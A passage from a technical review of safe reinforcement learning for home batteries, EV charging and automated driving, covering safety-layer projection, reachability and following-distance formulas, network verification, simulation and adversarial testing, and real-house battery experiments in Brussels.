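$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j(s,a) \le 0 \ \text{ for every limit } j$$

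where *ã* is the request, *s* the current situation and each *c<sub>j</sub>* a formula that is positive when an action breaks a limit.

For example, a home might have a 9.2 kW grid limit, no solar output and 3 kW of household demand. The policy requests 7.4 kW for the car and 2.5 kW to charge the battery.

1. The limit leaves 9.2 − 3 = 6.2 kW for the two devices.
2. The requests add up to 9.9 kW, which is 3.7 kW too much.
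3. The nearest permitted pair splits the cut equally, at 1.85 kW each.
4. The car gets 5.55 kW and the battery 0.65 kW.

Cutting the battery's share to zero would leave the car at 6.2 kW. This is slightly further from the request than equal cuts would be, at √(2.5² + 1.2²) = 2.77 compared with √(1.85² + 1.85²) = 2.62. But a family that needs the car in the morning would probably prefer it, so the action nearest the request, though safe in the model, isn't necessarily a good one.

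The answer also depends on the units. If the layer measures each cut as a share of the device's maximum power, taken here as 7.4 kW for the car and 2.5 kW for the battery, the car gets 4.08 kW and the battery 2.12 kW. Both versions respect the grid limit, so the proof doesn't help the designer choose between them.

Ceusters and colleagues address poor corrections with a method called OptLayerPolicy. When a request is far from anything permitted, the layer replaces it with an action from a simple fallback policy. They reason that such a request is unlikely to contain much useful information. In a simulated energy system with a heat pump, a boiler and storage, an untrained agent with OptLayerPolicy performed 92.4% as well as a fully trained agent without a safety layer, compared with 86.1% for projection alone.

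Ruddick and colleagues used OptLayerPolicy in the Brussels houses. The layer rechecked the 15-minute settings every 5 seconds against the latest measurements, so it could cut the car's charging if a cloud covered the solar panels. In the fallback, the battery followed its usual rule and the layer calculated how much power remained for the car. The layer also corrected the rule-based controller, which often emptied the battery early and then had to charge it and the car together.

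The grid limit is easy to write down because powers add up. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) warns that safety layers often approximate more complicated limits with straight lines, which may misrepresent strongly nonlinear systems. Some also assume that only one limit applies at a time, but in the home example, more than one of the limits on the car charger, battery and grid connection can apply at once.

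### Inside the policy or inside the environment

During training, engineers can treat the layer as part of the environment. The policy requests 7.4 and 2.5 kW, the layer reduces both, and the policy receives a reward as if the house had made the reductions. Engineers can instead make the layer the last stage of the policy, so that the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the request would change the corrected action. Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021) built an energy controller this way in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*.

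Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, proved that under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same in both places engineers can put the safety layer. The layer also enforces the same limits in either place, but its placement can affect how well the policy learns.

Both arrangements lose information. In the home example, requests of 6.55 and 1.65 kW would also have been changed to 5.55 and 0.65 kW. The reward would be the same as for the original requests, so training gets no indication that the smaller ones were closer to being acceptable. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. When the layer is part of the environment, the network that estimates action values should learn that all these requests are worth the same, which leaves the policy no gradient for improving them. In practice, the network's estimates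 are imperfect, and the errors can produce a nonzero gradient. When the layer is inside the policy, the gradient across these requests is exactly zero, however good the estimates are.

Every training update is the same whether the safety layer is in the environment or inside the policy, provided the policy samples its actions from a distribution and training estimates only the value of situations. Markgraf and colleagues tested policies that always choose the same action in a given situation, using simulations of a pendulum, a small drone, a vehicle avoiding obstacles and a building's energy system. Putting the layer in the environment worked clearly better in every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. Several training runs with the layer inside the policy failed to converge.

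A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores some of the lost information. With this kind of remedy, at least one version with the layer inside the policy matched or beat the improved environment version on every task, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. The comparison used the best of four penalty weights for each method, so a developer who can't try several may do worse. The Brussels penalty was constant, and Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proportional penalties often gave better results than constant ones.

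### Looking ahead with reachability analysis

A safety layer that checks only the present moment can approve an action that makes a later violation unavoidable, as with the car in the previous section that held its speed a tenth of a second too long. Markgraf and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if the system can still stay within its limits afterwards, for as long as it runs.

Reachability analysis is one way to check this. The program starts with every state the system could be in, given the accuracy of its sensors. It then calculates every state that could follow the proposed action, allowing for all the disturbances in the model, and repeats this for later steps. The action passes if none of these states breaks a limit and a safe continuation, such as braking to a stop, is still available.

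Yuan and colleagues use a simple version for car charging. It works backwards from the charge the driver needs at departure:

$$\text{lowest permitted charge} = \text{required charge} - h \times \text{maximum gain per hour}$$

where *h* is the number of charging hours left. Their simulated car has a 70 kWh battery and a 7.4 kW charger, so it can gain about 10 percentage points an hour. To leave with 80%, it must have at least 50% when three hours remain. Above that level the policy may sell energy from the car, and below it the layer makes the car charge. The formula needs the departure time, however, and a driver who leaves an hour early may find the car 10 points short.

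On the road, the program must also allow for what other people might do. Suppose another car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After one second, it could be anywhere in a stretch 5 metres long. After three seconds, the stretch is 45 metres long, because its length grows with the square of the time.

For a car following another in the same lane, the worst case reduces to a formula. It comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates during that time before it starts to brake. The minimum safe gap is

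$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

where *v<sub>r</sub>* and *v<sub>f</sub>* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration, *b<sub>r</sub>* is the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and *b<sub>f</sub>* is the hardest braking of the car in front.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, so it covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s before it brakes. The front car stops in 56.25 metres.

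| Rear car's braking | Rear car's braking distance | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 120.1 m | 79 m | 2.6 |
| 6 m/s² | 80.1 m | 39 m | 1.3 |

A safety layer can apply this rule to any planner, learned or not, by braking when the gap becomes too small. The formula covers only one kind of crash. Other rules in the same set deal with distance to the side, right of way and blocked views, but even a car that follows all the rules can be hit by another driver who breaks them.

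### Verifying the network itself

With a safety layer, engineers don't need to understand the policy. They can also try to prove a property of the network itself, for example that it never requests more than 2 kW for the car when household demand is above 7 kW.

Many networks consist of units that output zero for a negative input (off) and pass a positive input through unchanged (on). For any given combination of on and off units, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. The policy network that Yuan and colleagues trained has two layers of 256 such units, which allow up to 2⁵¹² combinations, too many to check one by one. Verification programs rule out large groups of combinations together, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units.

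A faster method calculates a range for each unit and passes the ranges through the network. These ranges always contain the true values but may be too wide to be useful. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always zero, but a program that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, so the program may fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

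In 2017, researchers at Stanford used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 units. Later programs can handle much larger image networks, but they typically prove only that small changes to a particular picture don't change the network's answer. They can't prove that a car brakes for every pedestrian, because nobody can define mathematically which images contain one.

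Krasowski considers it infeasible to verify a complete policy in advance for many driving tasks, because engineers would have to identify every traffic situation that might occur and repeat the proof after each update. A home battery policy with seven numerical inputs is much better suited to advance verification, at least for limits on a single decision. Proving something about the policy's behavior over a whole month would also require a model of the household.

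### Where the proof stops

All these proofs depend on a model and a list of limits. In the home example, a correct calculation can still lead to an overload. Suppose the house uses 3 kW, the car draws 7.4 kW and the battery supplies 1.5 kW. The grid provides the remaining 8.9 kW, which is within the limit, so the layer changes nothing. If the battery then stops unexpectedly, the load on the grid connection rises to 10.4 kW, which exceeds the limit.

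This kind of error occurred in Brussels. Two of the batteries would not discharge below 5% charge, and one of these also lost 500 watts at 10%. Another could keep discharging below 10%, but if it stopped there, it had to recharge before it could start again. Ruddick and colleagues found none of these rules in the manufacturers' documentation. In the layer's model, the batteries could still supply power in these cases. This error explains many of the times a house exceeded its grid limit, including some when the layer did nothing.

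Measurements also caused problems because they came from devices that reported at different times, so a sudden drop in solar output could briefly produce a large error in the calculated total. The layer's limits also applied to the wrong kind of power at first. Lowering the permitted maximum by a few hundred watts would have absorbed many of the small errors, but not the sudden loss of a battery supplying 1.5 kW.

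The braking figure is just as critical on the road. Suppose engineers assume a car can brake at 6 m/s² and it keeps the resulting 39-metre gap, but its worn tyres allow only 4 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 64 km/h. The formula would have given the correct distance with the correct braking figure. A planner with perfect braking data can also fail if its cameras don't detect the car ahead.

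RL can make errors in the model more harmful because training rewards a policy for exploiting them. In the simulation by Ceusters and colleagues, producing less heat saved money, so the agents pushed the system to the heat-supply limit and profited from inaccuracies in the layer's formulas. Despite its "hard" constraints, the trained agent with OptLayerPolicy missed the required heat by an average of 2.4% of the range of demand, compared with 8.1% without a layer. Part of the remaining error arose because the simulation left out a real plant's low-level controllers. The researchers then had the layer improve its formulas from data, which cut the error in its heat pump model from 3.64% to 1.14%. Costs and comfort together improved, but the heat shortfall didn't.

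How well a layer works therefore depends on the controller it corrects. A policy that rarely approaches a limit gives the layer fewer chances to be wrong. In Brussels, the same layer checked every controller, yet the houses drew about 22 times as much energy above the limit with RL as with the decision tree, which generally charged the car at lower power. With the fixed rules, they drew 408.4 watt-hours above the limit, which was between the other two results.

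Sometimes no permitted action exists. The recorded household demand used in the Brussels tests peaks at 9,229 watts, so with no sun and an empty battery, the house can exceed the 9.2 kW limit even with the car charger off. On the road, another driver may cut in 15 metres ahead, leaving less than the minimum gap. Markgraf and colleagues' guarantee applies only when at least one safe action exists.

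The proofs are still useful because they reduce what engineers have to test. Measuring how hard a car brakes, or how a battery behaves when nearly empty, is much easier than testing a policy in every situation. A short list of such measurements covers most of the proofs' assumptions for a home battery, but the assumptions for a car also include what other people will do and whether the car can detect them, which are the hardest parts of driving.

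### The objection from over-caution

A safety layer that guards against everything other people could do may leave a car unable to move. Krasowski notes that loosely written safety requirements can mean that only trivial actions pass the check, such as standing still at a city junction. Following distances can also be excessive. On a busy motorway, other drivers will move into a 79-metre gap, and a car that brakes each time to restore it will annoy and perhaps endanger the drivers behind.

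One reply is to make the assumptions more precise. Better brakes can halve the gap, as the table above shows, and a rule that other drivers normally stay in their lanes removes many imagined collisions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes reasonable behaviour for this reason. The car can then move through traffic, but the proof no longer covers people who behave unreasonably. Developers can also accept a small, stated probability of violation instead of ruling violations out.

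Another option is to train the policy with the safety layer in place, so that it learns to account for the layer's corrections. Krasowski reports that agents trained this way typically learned at least as fast as agents trained with safety included only in the reward. In the Wellington simulation, the home was outside its comfort range for 104 hours a year when the layer was present during training, compared with 196 hours when the researchers added it afterwards. Training with the layer also led to higher annual costs, at 3,273 New Zealand dollars instead of 3,070.

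Removing the safety layer altogether cut costs to 3,025 dollars, a difference of about 8%, but most of the saving came from providing a worse service. The home was outside its comfort range for 877 hours, and the car was undercharged on 122 days. Ceusters and colleagues found that agents trained with a safety layer scored about 3% better than one trained without, though the score counted missed heating as well as money.

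These results come from simulated energy systems, where caution causes little inconvenience. Cutting the car's charging power from 7.4 to 5.55 kW, as in the example above, makes a 15 kWh charge take about 40 minutes longer, and most cars are parked all night. Driving leaves less room for such delays. Companies that use a separate check on a learned planner, as Waymo does with its validation layer, have to make the check loose enough for the car to merge and turn across traffic. Each time they loosen it, they rely on another assumption about what other drivers will do.

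## What simulation shows and misses

Engineers can't prove their assumptions about how other drivers will respond to a car, so developers study those responses mostly in simulation. They can simulate a child running into the road ten thousand times without hurting anyone, and can repeat exactly the same moment after each change to the software. The results apply to real roads only to the extent that the simulated people, vehicles and sensors behave like real ones.

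### Recorded traffic and traffic that reacts

The cheapest test replays a recording of human driving and compares the software's proposed path with the human's at each moment. The recording can't show what would have followed from the software's own decisions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as one reason why replay scores differ from scores in closed-loop simulation, where the car goes where the software sends it. Replay also counts a good alternative path as an error. Closed-loop scores, however, depend partly on the simulator's physics and on chance.

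A closed-loop simulator needs some way to move the other road users. *DriveE2E* (2025) makes them follow their recorded paths while it generates new camera views for the tested car. Their motion is realistic and repeatable, but they can't respond to the tested car. If it brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may hit it. Other simulators use a simple rule that sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces this rule with learned driver models that behave in more varied ways.

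When a driving model is tested in reactive traffic, the result also depends on the quality of the simulated drivers, so this is not always a better test than recorded traffic. For example, simulated drivers who always brake in time can make an aggressive car look safe. For this reason, *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its model among reacting vehicles but tests it among recorded ones.

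Replay is still useful for comparing similar systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes research by Waymo in which replay error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship as developers added data and computing power. The relationship held within one family of networks but not between families. Replay can therefore help a company compare successive versions of its own planner, but a buyer can't rely on it to choose between two companies.

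NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, is a compromise. A simulated car follows the software's plan for four seconds while the other road users replay their recorded movements. The original score is

$$S = N \times D \times \frac{5P + 5T + 2C}{12}$$

where *N* falls when the car causes a collision, *D* falls when it leaves the road, and *P*, *T* and *C* measure progress, time to collision and comfort. All five lie between 0 and 1. Driving on the correct side of the road has no weight.

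*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect of this omission with 42 pairs of paths. The two paths in each pair matched in almost everything the score measures, but one took the car the wrong way along a lane, for an average of 8.8 metres. The average score of the wrong-way paths differed from that of the others by about 0.00002. NAVSIM's second version does include driving direction in its score.

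Such gaps matter more when developers use the score as a reward. Zhu and colleagues compared five planners trained by imitation with versions trained by RL. All five RL versions scored higher on NAVSIM, but four kept to their lanes less well. The fifth also kept to its lane better, perhaps because its imitation version had more room to improve. In closed-loop tests, RL raised another planner's score by 0.034 with recorded traffic and by 0.067 with traffic that reacted to the planner. The planner stayed on the road more reliably, but its acceleration changed more abruptly.

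### Searching for failures

Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so developers construct them. A scenario test specifies a road, the other road users and what they do, such as a van cutting in from the right. Developers vary the details from run to run. Five details with 20 possible values each give 3.2 million versions of the same cut-in, most of them harmless.

A search program focuses testing on the dangerous versions of a scenario. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) took typical scenarios from a Chinese database of real crashes and used them to test Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The search used simulated annealing, which makes random changes and mostly keeps those that bring the car closer to a crash, but occasionally accepts changes that move it further away so that the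 search doesn't get stuck. This method covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than random testing did.

Developers can also train a second RL agent to make the first one fail. In *ScenePilot* (2026), such an agent controlled another vehicle while the tested car turned left across traffic. It caused collisions in 83% to 99% of runs, depending on which of three RL-trained drivers it faced. This kind of test is useful for finding weaknesses, but its collision rates are a poor measure of risk on the road because the second agent is trained to cause crashes.

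The simulated people in these crashes also need to behave like real people. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that the proportion of emergency responses was 22% in its generated crashes and 32% in real ones. The proportion was 12% when the generator had no examples from real crashes to draw on. If simulated drivers brake and swerve less than real drivers do, the simulator will probably produce some crashes that would not happen on the road.

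### Dangerous traffic with a correction

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a study published in *Nature*, found a way to use an adversary and still estimate how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic. In their basic highway simulation, the tested car crashed once in about 6.3 million drives of 400 metres. Estimating a crash rate *p* this small to within 30%, with 90% confidence, requires about

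$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645}{0.3}\right)^2 \frac{1}{p} \approx \frac{30}{p}$$

drives, which amounts to waiting for 30 crashes. In this case that is 190 million drives.

Every tenth of a second, each simulated driver chooses one of 31 accelerations or a lane change to the left or right, normally with probabilities taken from recordings of human driving. To speed up the test, a program picks the vehicle best placed to cause a crash, and a neural network sets the probability that this vehicle makes a dangerous move. The other vehicles keep their usual probabilities.

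Training such a network is difficult because almost nothing that happens in traffic has any bearing on a crash. Ordinary RL made no progress on a simpler task, in which an agent only had to make the tested car crash. The agent learned after the researchers discarded every moment without a significant risk of an imminent crash, which removed 99.3% of the steps, and joined up the rest. The method is named for the greater density of useful information in the remaining data.

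The adversary makes crashes far too common, so each one has to count for less. The correction, called importance sampling, multiplies each crash by a weight:

$$W = \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here *P* is the probability of the other drivers' actions *u* in situation *s* in ordinary traffic, and *q* is their probability in the dangerous version. The weight is the product of these ratios over every step of the drive.

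Suppose a sharp cut-in happens in one ordinary drive in 10,000 and the adversary makes it happen in one in 10. Each crash after a cut-in is then weighted by 0.0001/0.1, or one thousandth. If 1,000 drives with the adversary include 100 cut-ins, and 20 of those end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or 2 in 100,000. Ordinary traffic would give the same rate, since one drive in 10,000 has a cut-in and a fifth of those crash.

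In the highway simulation, the adversary raised the crash rate about 20,000 times, so each crash was given an average weight of one 20,000th. The weighted rate agreed, within the precision of the experiment, with the rate from 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic. The estimate needed 91,000 drives on average instead of 190 million, which is 2,100 times fewer. For drives of 25 kilometres, it needed 940 times fewer. Without retraining, the adversary also gave an accurate estimate for a second model of a self-driving car.

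Feng and colleagues then tested a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware on two test tracks in Michigan. A computer simulated the other vehicles and synchronized their positions with the real car. The crash estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Reaching it in ordinary traffic would have taken more than 20 million tests for each track.

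The researchers call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the estimates from their own simulation of ordinary traffic. If that simulation contains no drunk driver on the wrong side of the road, weighting the other crashes can't make up for the missing ones. The study mainly varied vehicle movement and road shape, leaving weather for later work. Virtual vehicles also can't show whether the car's sensors would have detected real ones. When the researchers trained the adversary differently, the estimated crash rate was too low. They could detect this by comparing the estimate with their long run of ordinary simulated traffic, but a developer who uses the method to avoid such a run would have nothing to compare it with.

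Later work simulates a wider range of dangers. *TeraSim* (2025) applies the same kind of adversary in a larger traffic simulator and can produce several unlikely events in a row, which ordinary simulation almost never does. If two independent events each occur in one drive in 1,000, both occur in only one drive in a million. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2025), by Lu, Wang and colleagues, including Feng, uses crash records to model how drivers, pedestrians and cyclists pass from normal to risky behaviour. This addresses part of the missing-driver problem, but only for behaviour that appears in the records.

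### A simulated human as a yardstick

Some simulated crashes could not be avoided by any driver. To judge the rest, a developer needs to know what a good human driver would have done in the same situation. In June 2026, Waymo introduced the Reference Driver (ReD), a computer model of a careful and competent human driver that it developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo uses it to assess how well its driving software avoids crashes.

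Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, represents a sober driver whose eyes are on the conflict and focuses on when that driver would react. ReD also models what the driver does next. The simulated driver starts with beliefs about what other road users intend and updates them as the scene develops. Evidence against these beliefs accumulates as "surprise", and the driver chooses to brake, swerve or do both. The driver can also slow down before a conflict begins, for example when it is unclear whether another driver will give way.

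The underlying theory, active inference, comes from neuroscience and treats behaviour as an attempt to avoid surprise. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) describes a model based on it and tests the model in three conflicts: a car ahead that brakes, an oncoming vehicle that strays across the centre line, and a driver who fails to give way at a junction. The model reproduced many known findings about how people respond.

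ReD runs without human annotators, so it could be applied to thousands of scenarios. It is also a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. But Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely ReD matches real drivers, and a model that reacts slightly too slowly would make the company's cars look better than they are. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check the model's behaviour. Even an accurate model would still need the simulator to supply a realistic conflict.

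### Simulated homes

For home energy control, Ruddick compared methods on public benchmarks as well as in the Brussels test houses. One benchmark, ANM6-Easy, is a small electricity grid with a solar plant, a wind farm and a large battery. The score combines energy losses with breaches of the grid's limits. Soft actor-critic, a popular RL algorithm, came close to MPC with a perfect forecast. Apart from a few bad runs, it also slightly beat Ruddick's own method, TreeC, which learns decision trees. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another popular algorithm, did worse, and three of its training runs scored so badly that the thesis leaves them off its chart.

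On BOPTEST, a set of simulated buildings for comparing controllers, the task was to heat a house cheaply and comfortably with a heat pump. The RL controllers varied in their inputs and settings, and some did so badly on both cost and comfort that they also fell outside the chart. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how RL will do on another, or even in a second training run on the same one. The thesis also includes the 2022 CityLearn challenge, a competition to control batteries in a simulated neighbourhood, and reports that TreeC was competitive with MPC and RL across its benchmarks.

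Ruddick also simulated a representative set of Belgian homes with heat pumps, water heaters, car chargers and solar panels, comparing fixed rules with MPC and TreeC. MPC and TreeC reduced bills, particularly in poorly insulated homes and those with car chargers or solar panels, but on average the savings did not cover the current cost and effort of installing them. The comparison did not include RL, which would have to save more than these methods or cost less to install to be worth installing. Small savings also limit how much anyone will spend on showing that the controller is safe.

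### What counts as a violation

The Wellington simulation by Yuan and colleagues compared five controllers over the year 2024. The RL controllers had trained on data from 2023. The researchers deliberately made the forecasts inaccurate, with typical errors of 1.3 °C in temperature, 18% in solar output and 9% in price.

| Controller | Annual cost (NZ$) | Hours outside comfort range | Days car undercharged | Weeks over comfort budget |
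|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL with chance constraints and safety layer | 3,266 | 103 | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 3,575 | 329 | 0 | 1.9% |
| MPC | 2,683 | 1,443 | 4 | 3.8% |
| RL with fixed penalties and simple corrections | 3,062 | 726 | 0 | 29.6% |
| RL with fixed penalties only | 3,260 | 3,325 | 73 | 73.8% |

Yuan and colleagues accept a controller if it never leaves the car undercharged and exceeds its weekly budgets in at most 10% of weeks. Only their controller and the fixed rules pass, and their controller costs 8.6% less than the rules. Results can also depend heavily on chance. Of the five training runs in the last row, one undercharged the car every day and the other four broke the comfort limit.

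MPC failed the test, but its violations were small. It spent 1,443 hours outside the comfort range, totalling about 221 degree-hours, so during those hours the house was on average about 0.15 °C too warm or too cold. On four days it missed the charging target by roughly one percentage point, or about 4 kilometres of driving. Many households would accept violations this small to save NZ$583 a year. MPC also had no safety layer. It planned right up to the edge of the comfort range, and with accurate forecasts it was outside the range for only 103 hours. A small margin might have prevented most of the violations.

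Another test changed driving habits well beyond the range the method allows for. The typical departure came 2.6 hours earlier, the return 5 hours later, and trips became about three times as long. With perfect forecasts, the controllers that had passed undercharged the car on at most one day, while the number of days MPC undercharged it rose from 5 to 14. This supports the safety layer, although the simulation always gave it the correct departure time.

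*A Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Battery Storage Scheduling* (Ghione, Randazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of an Italian transport hub with 22 megawatts of solar panels and a 10 megawatt-hour battery, hundreds of times the size of a home's. The RL controller earns a small bonus for each hour without a violation. If an action looks unsafe, a shield makes the controller do nothing instead.

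| Controller | Hours with a violation | Active hours with a violation | Net annual electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with perfect forecasts | 0% | 0% | €16.92 million |
| MPC with realistic forecasts | 4.50% | 25.16% | €17.05 million |
| RL with bonus and shield | 1.55% | 6.47% | €17.13 million |
| RL with shield only | 1.26% | 10.33% | €17.15 million |
| RL with constrained training | 16.96% | 79.33% | €17.23 million |

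The combined RL controller had 74% fewer violations than MPC with realistic forecasts per active hour, meaning an hour in which the controller commanded the battery to charge or discharge. Over all hours, the version with only a shield had the fewest violations, partly because it used the battery less.

Most violations by MPC and the shielded controllers were requests to charge with more solar power than turned out to be available. The study's rules forbid charging from the grid, so in the tests the battery stayed idle whenever a controller made such a request. The violation rate therefore measures errors in forecasting solar power more than danger to the battery. Across all controllers, 76% of violations fell between 10:00 and 15:00, when solar output is highest.

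The RL controller's extra caution cost about €83,000 a year compared with MPC, more than a quarter of the roughly €312,000 gap between the best and worst controllers. Ghione and colleagues describe the difference as under 1%, which is correct as a share of the hub's whole electricity bill, but most of that bill would be the same with any controller. As in Wellington, the study had no MPC controller with a comparable safety margin, so it can't separate the benefit of RL from the benefit of caution. The controller was trained on 12 days of 2023 and tested on the whole year, including those days, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform in a year with different prices.

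### When many homes respond to the same price

Simulating one house at a time can't show what happens when a whole street charges at once. Suppose 13 homes share a cable that the grid company sized for an average of 4 kW each, or 52 kW in total, because neighbours rarely use their heaviest appliances at the same time. If the price is lowest at 04:00 and every controller starts charging the car and the battery then, each home may draw its full 9.2 kW. The total of nearly 120 kW would overload the cable even though every safety layer had worked correctly.

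The reverse can happen at the evening price peak, when many batteries exporting power at once can push the local voltage too high. On a larger scale, the batteries can change the price itself, so savings calculated from past prices shrink as more households buy the product. If all the homes run the same policy, a single update can move them all to a new hour on the same night.

Researchers have to simulate the grid together with the homes to detect these effects. *Comparison of machine learning and MPC methods* (2025), in the University of Waterloo's archive, does this for 13 homes with solar panels and batteries on a standard model of a German local grid. It compares a rule-based controller with MPC, RL and imitation learning. Both MPC and the learned controllers could improve on the rule-based controller, depending on the forecasts. The learned controllers needed less computing than MPC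 but generally did worse on the study's objective and violated the grid's limits more often. The researchers judged imitation learning the best practical compromise.

Grid companies and manufacturers could reduce the problem by giving homes different tariffs, adding random delays, or setting a shared limit that changes with the load on the cable. Each remedy would alter the conditions the policy was trained for, so developers would have to repeat their simulations with it in place.

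### Checking the simulator

A simulator can hide failures if its conditions are easier than reality, or waste engineers' time on false alarms if they are harder. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. It cites evidence that some failures found in simulation do not recur on the physical vehicle, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system.

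The most direct check compares simulated conditions with real ones, such as whether simulated rain scatters light as real rain does. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) contrasts this with an indirect check, which compares how the system behaves in simulation and in reality. In one example, researchers ran the same planning and control software on a real road and in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, then compared steering angles and distances from the intended path. The indirect check is closer to what a safety engineer needs to know, because simulated rain can look convincing and still fail to hide a cyclist from the camera as real rain would.

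*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) argues that a test should check whether the software relies on the same evidence in simulation and on the road, as well as whether it behaves the same way. A detector might recognize simulated pedestrians by their unnaturally sharp outlines and real ones by their shape. Its scores in the two settings could match on a clear day, but the simulated tests would be a poor guide to its performance in fog.

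Nearly all of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review report some kind of check, but only 61, about a quarter, report measures from more than one of the review's four areas (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). A simulator that models tyres accurately but pedestrians unrealistically could pass a check on the tyres alone.

Training and testing in the same simulator hides errors that a separate test might reveal. If the simulated car never has worn tyres, as in the earlier braking example, the policy learns to leave a gap that suits good tyres, and it passes every simulated test because those tests also assume good tyres. A million tests without a crash would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about three in a million, but that limit would apply only to cars with good tyres. More tests would lower the limit without correcting the error.

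The Wellington study has a milder version of this problem. Its safety layer predicts the indoor temperature with the same equation that simulates the house, so its predictions are more accurate than they would be in a real home. Suppose it is 5 °C outside and the house is at its lower limit of 20 °C. According to the equation, holding that temperature takes 0.75 kW of heating. If a real heat pump delivered 20% less heat than the equation assumes, the temperature would settle about 0.2 °C below the limit, even with hourly corrections, and the study would count each hour below the limit as a violation.

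A simple way to check whether results depend on the simulator is to change one part of it. Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of turning a planner's path into movement. In one, the car followed the path exactly. In the other, a steering controller and a simple vehicle model determined the movement, so the car could deviate from the path. Some of the gains from optimizing planners for the score became losses when the method was switched. The scenes and scoring were the same, so those gains depended on how the simulator moved the car.

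Developers can also vary uncertain quantities such as grip and reaction times during training, and run the final tests in a simulator built by another team. Two teams may still make the same mistake, especially if both rely on the same traffic recordings or the same manufacturer's data sheet. Measurements from real equipment can expose a shared mistake. When Ruddick moved from simulation to real batteries, both TreeC and MPC did worse than the simulations had predicted.

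## Experiments in real household installations

A physical installation can fail in ways nobody thought to simulate. For example, a battery may stop responding when it is full. Ruddick and colleagues tested RL on real home batteries in a laboratory at Zellik, just outside Brussels, from 11 April to 17 June 2024. They compared it with fixed rules, MPC and TreeC, which learns decision trees.

### Four houses without occupants

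The laboratory reproduces the electrical circuits of four houses using real solar panels, batteries, inverters and grid meters. Outdoor electric heaters replace the household appliances and car charger. A computer adjusts the heaters to match the recorded consumption of a real home, about 3,400 kWh a year, and the charging sessions of a real driver, who plugged in 315 times in 386 days. A bad control decision could therefore trip a real breaker, but no resident depended on the car being charged.

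The houses had different batteries and solar panels, so a controller that stayed in one house might have had an unfair advantage. The researchers therefore moved the controllers between houses at 15:00 each day. Four controllers can occupy four houses in 24 ways, and the schedule included each arrangement twice, in random order. This took 48 days and gave every controller 12 days in each house.

Each battery had to be full at 15:00 so that the next controller started from the same point. If a battery was behind schedule, a separate program charged it at full power, and did the same for a car that was due to leave. The equal starting point made the comparison fairer, but the battery and the car sometimes had to charge together shortly before the switch between controllers, which put a heavy load on the grid connection.

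To check that the rotation was fair, the researchers calculated what MPC with perfect forecasts would have cost on each controller's days and houses. The four costs were between €137.9 and €139.5, so no controller had a much easier schedule.

### How the RL agent learned

Each house had its own RL agent, with the seven inputs described earlier. The researchers first trained the agents to imitate fixed rules. They calculated what the rules would have done with the battery and the charger, given the solar output, household demand and charging sessions from January to March 2024. This is a practical way to start, because a home that already has a rule-based system can supply such records without a simulator.

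The imitation was rough. On data held back from training, it explained between 46% and 58% of the variation in the rules' power settings, and its average error was 299 to 481 watts, depending on the house. Once in the houses, the agents updated their networks after every four decisions. The reward for each quarter-hour was

$$R_t = -\left(E^{\text{in}}_t\, p^{\text{buy}}_t - E^{\text{out}}_t\, p^{\text{sell}}_t + 0.114\, E^{\text{in}}_t\right) - z_t$$

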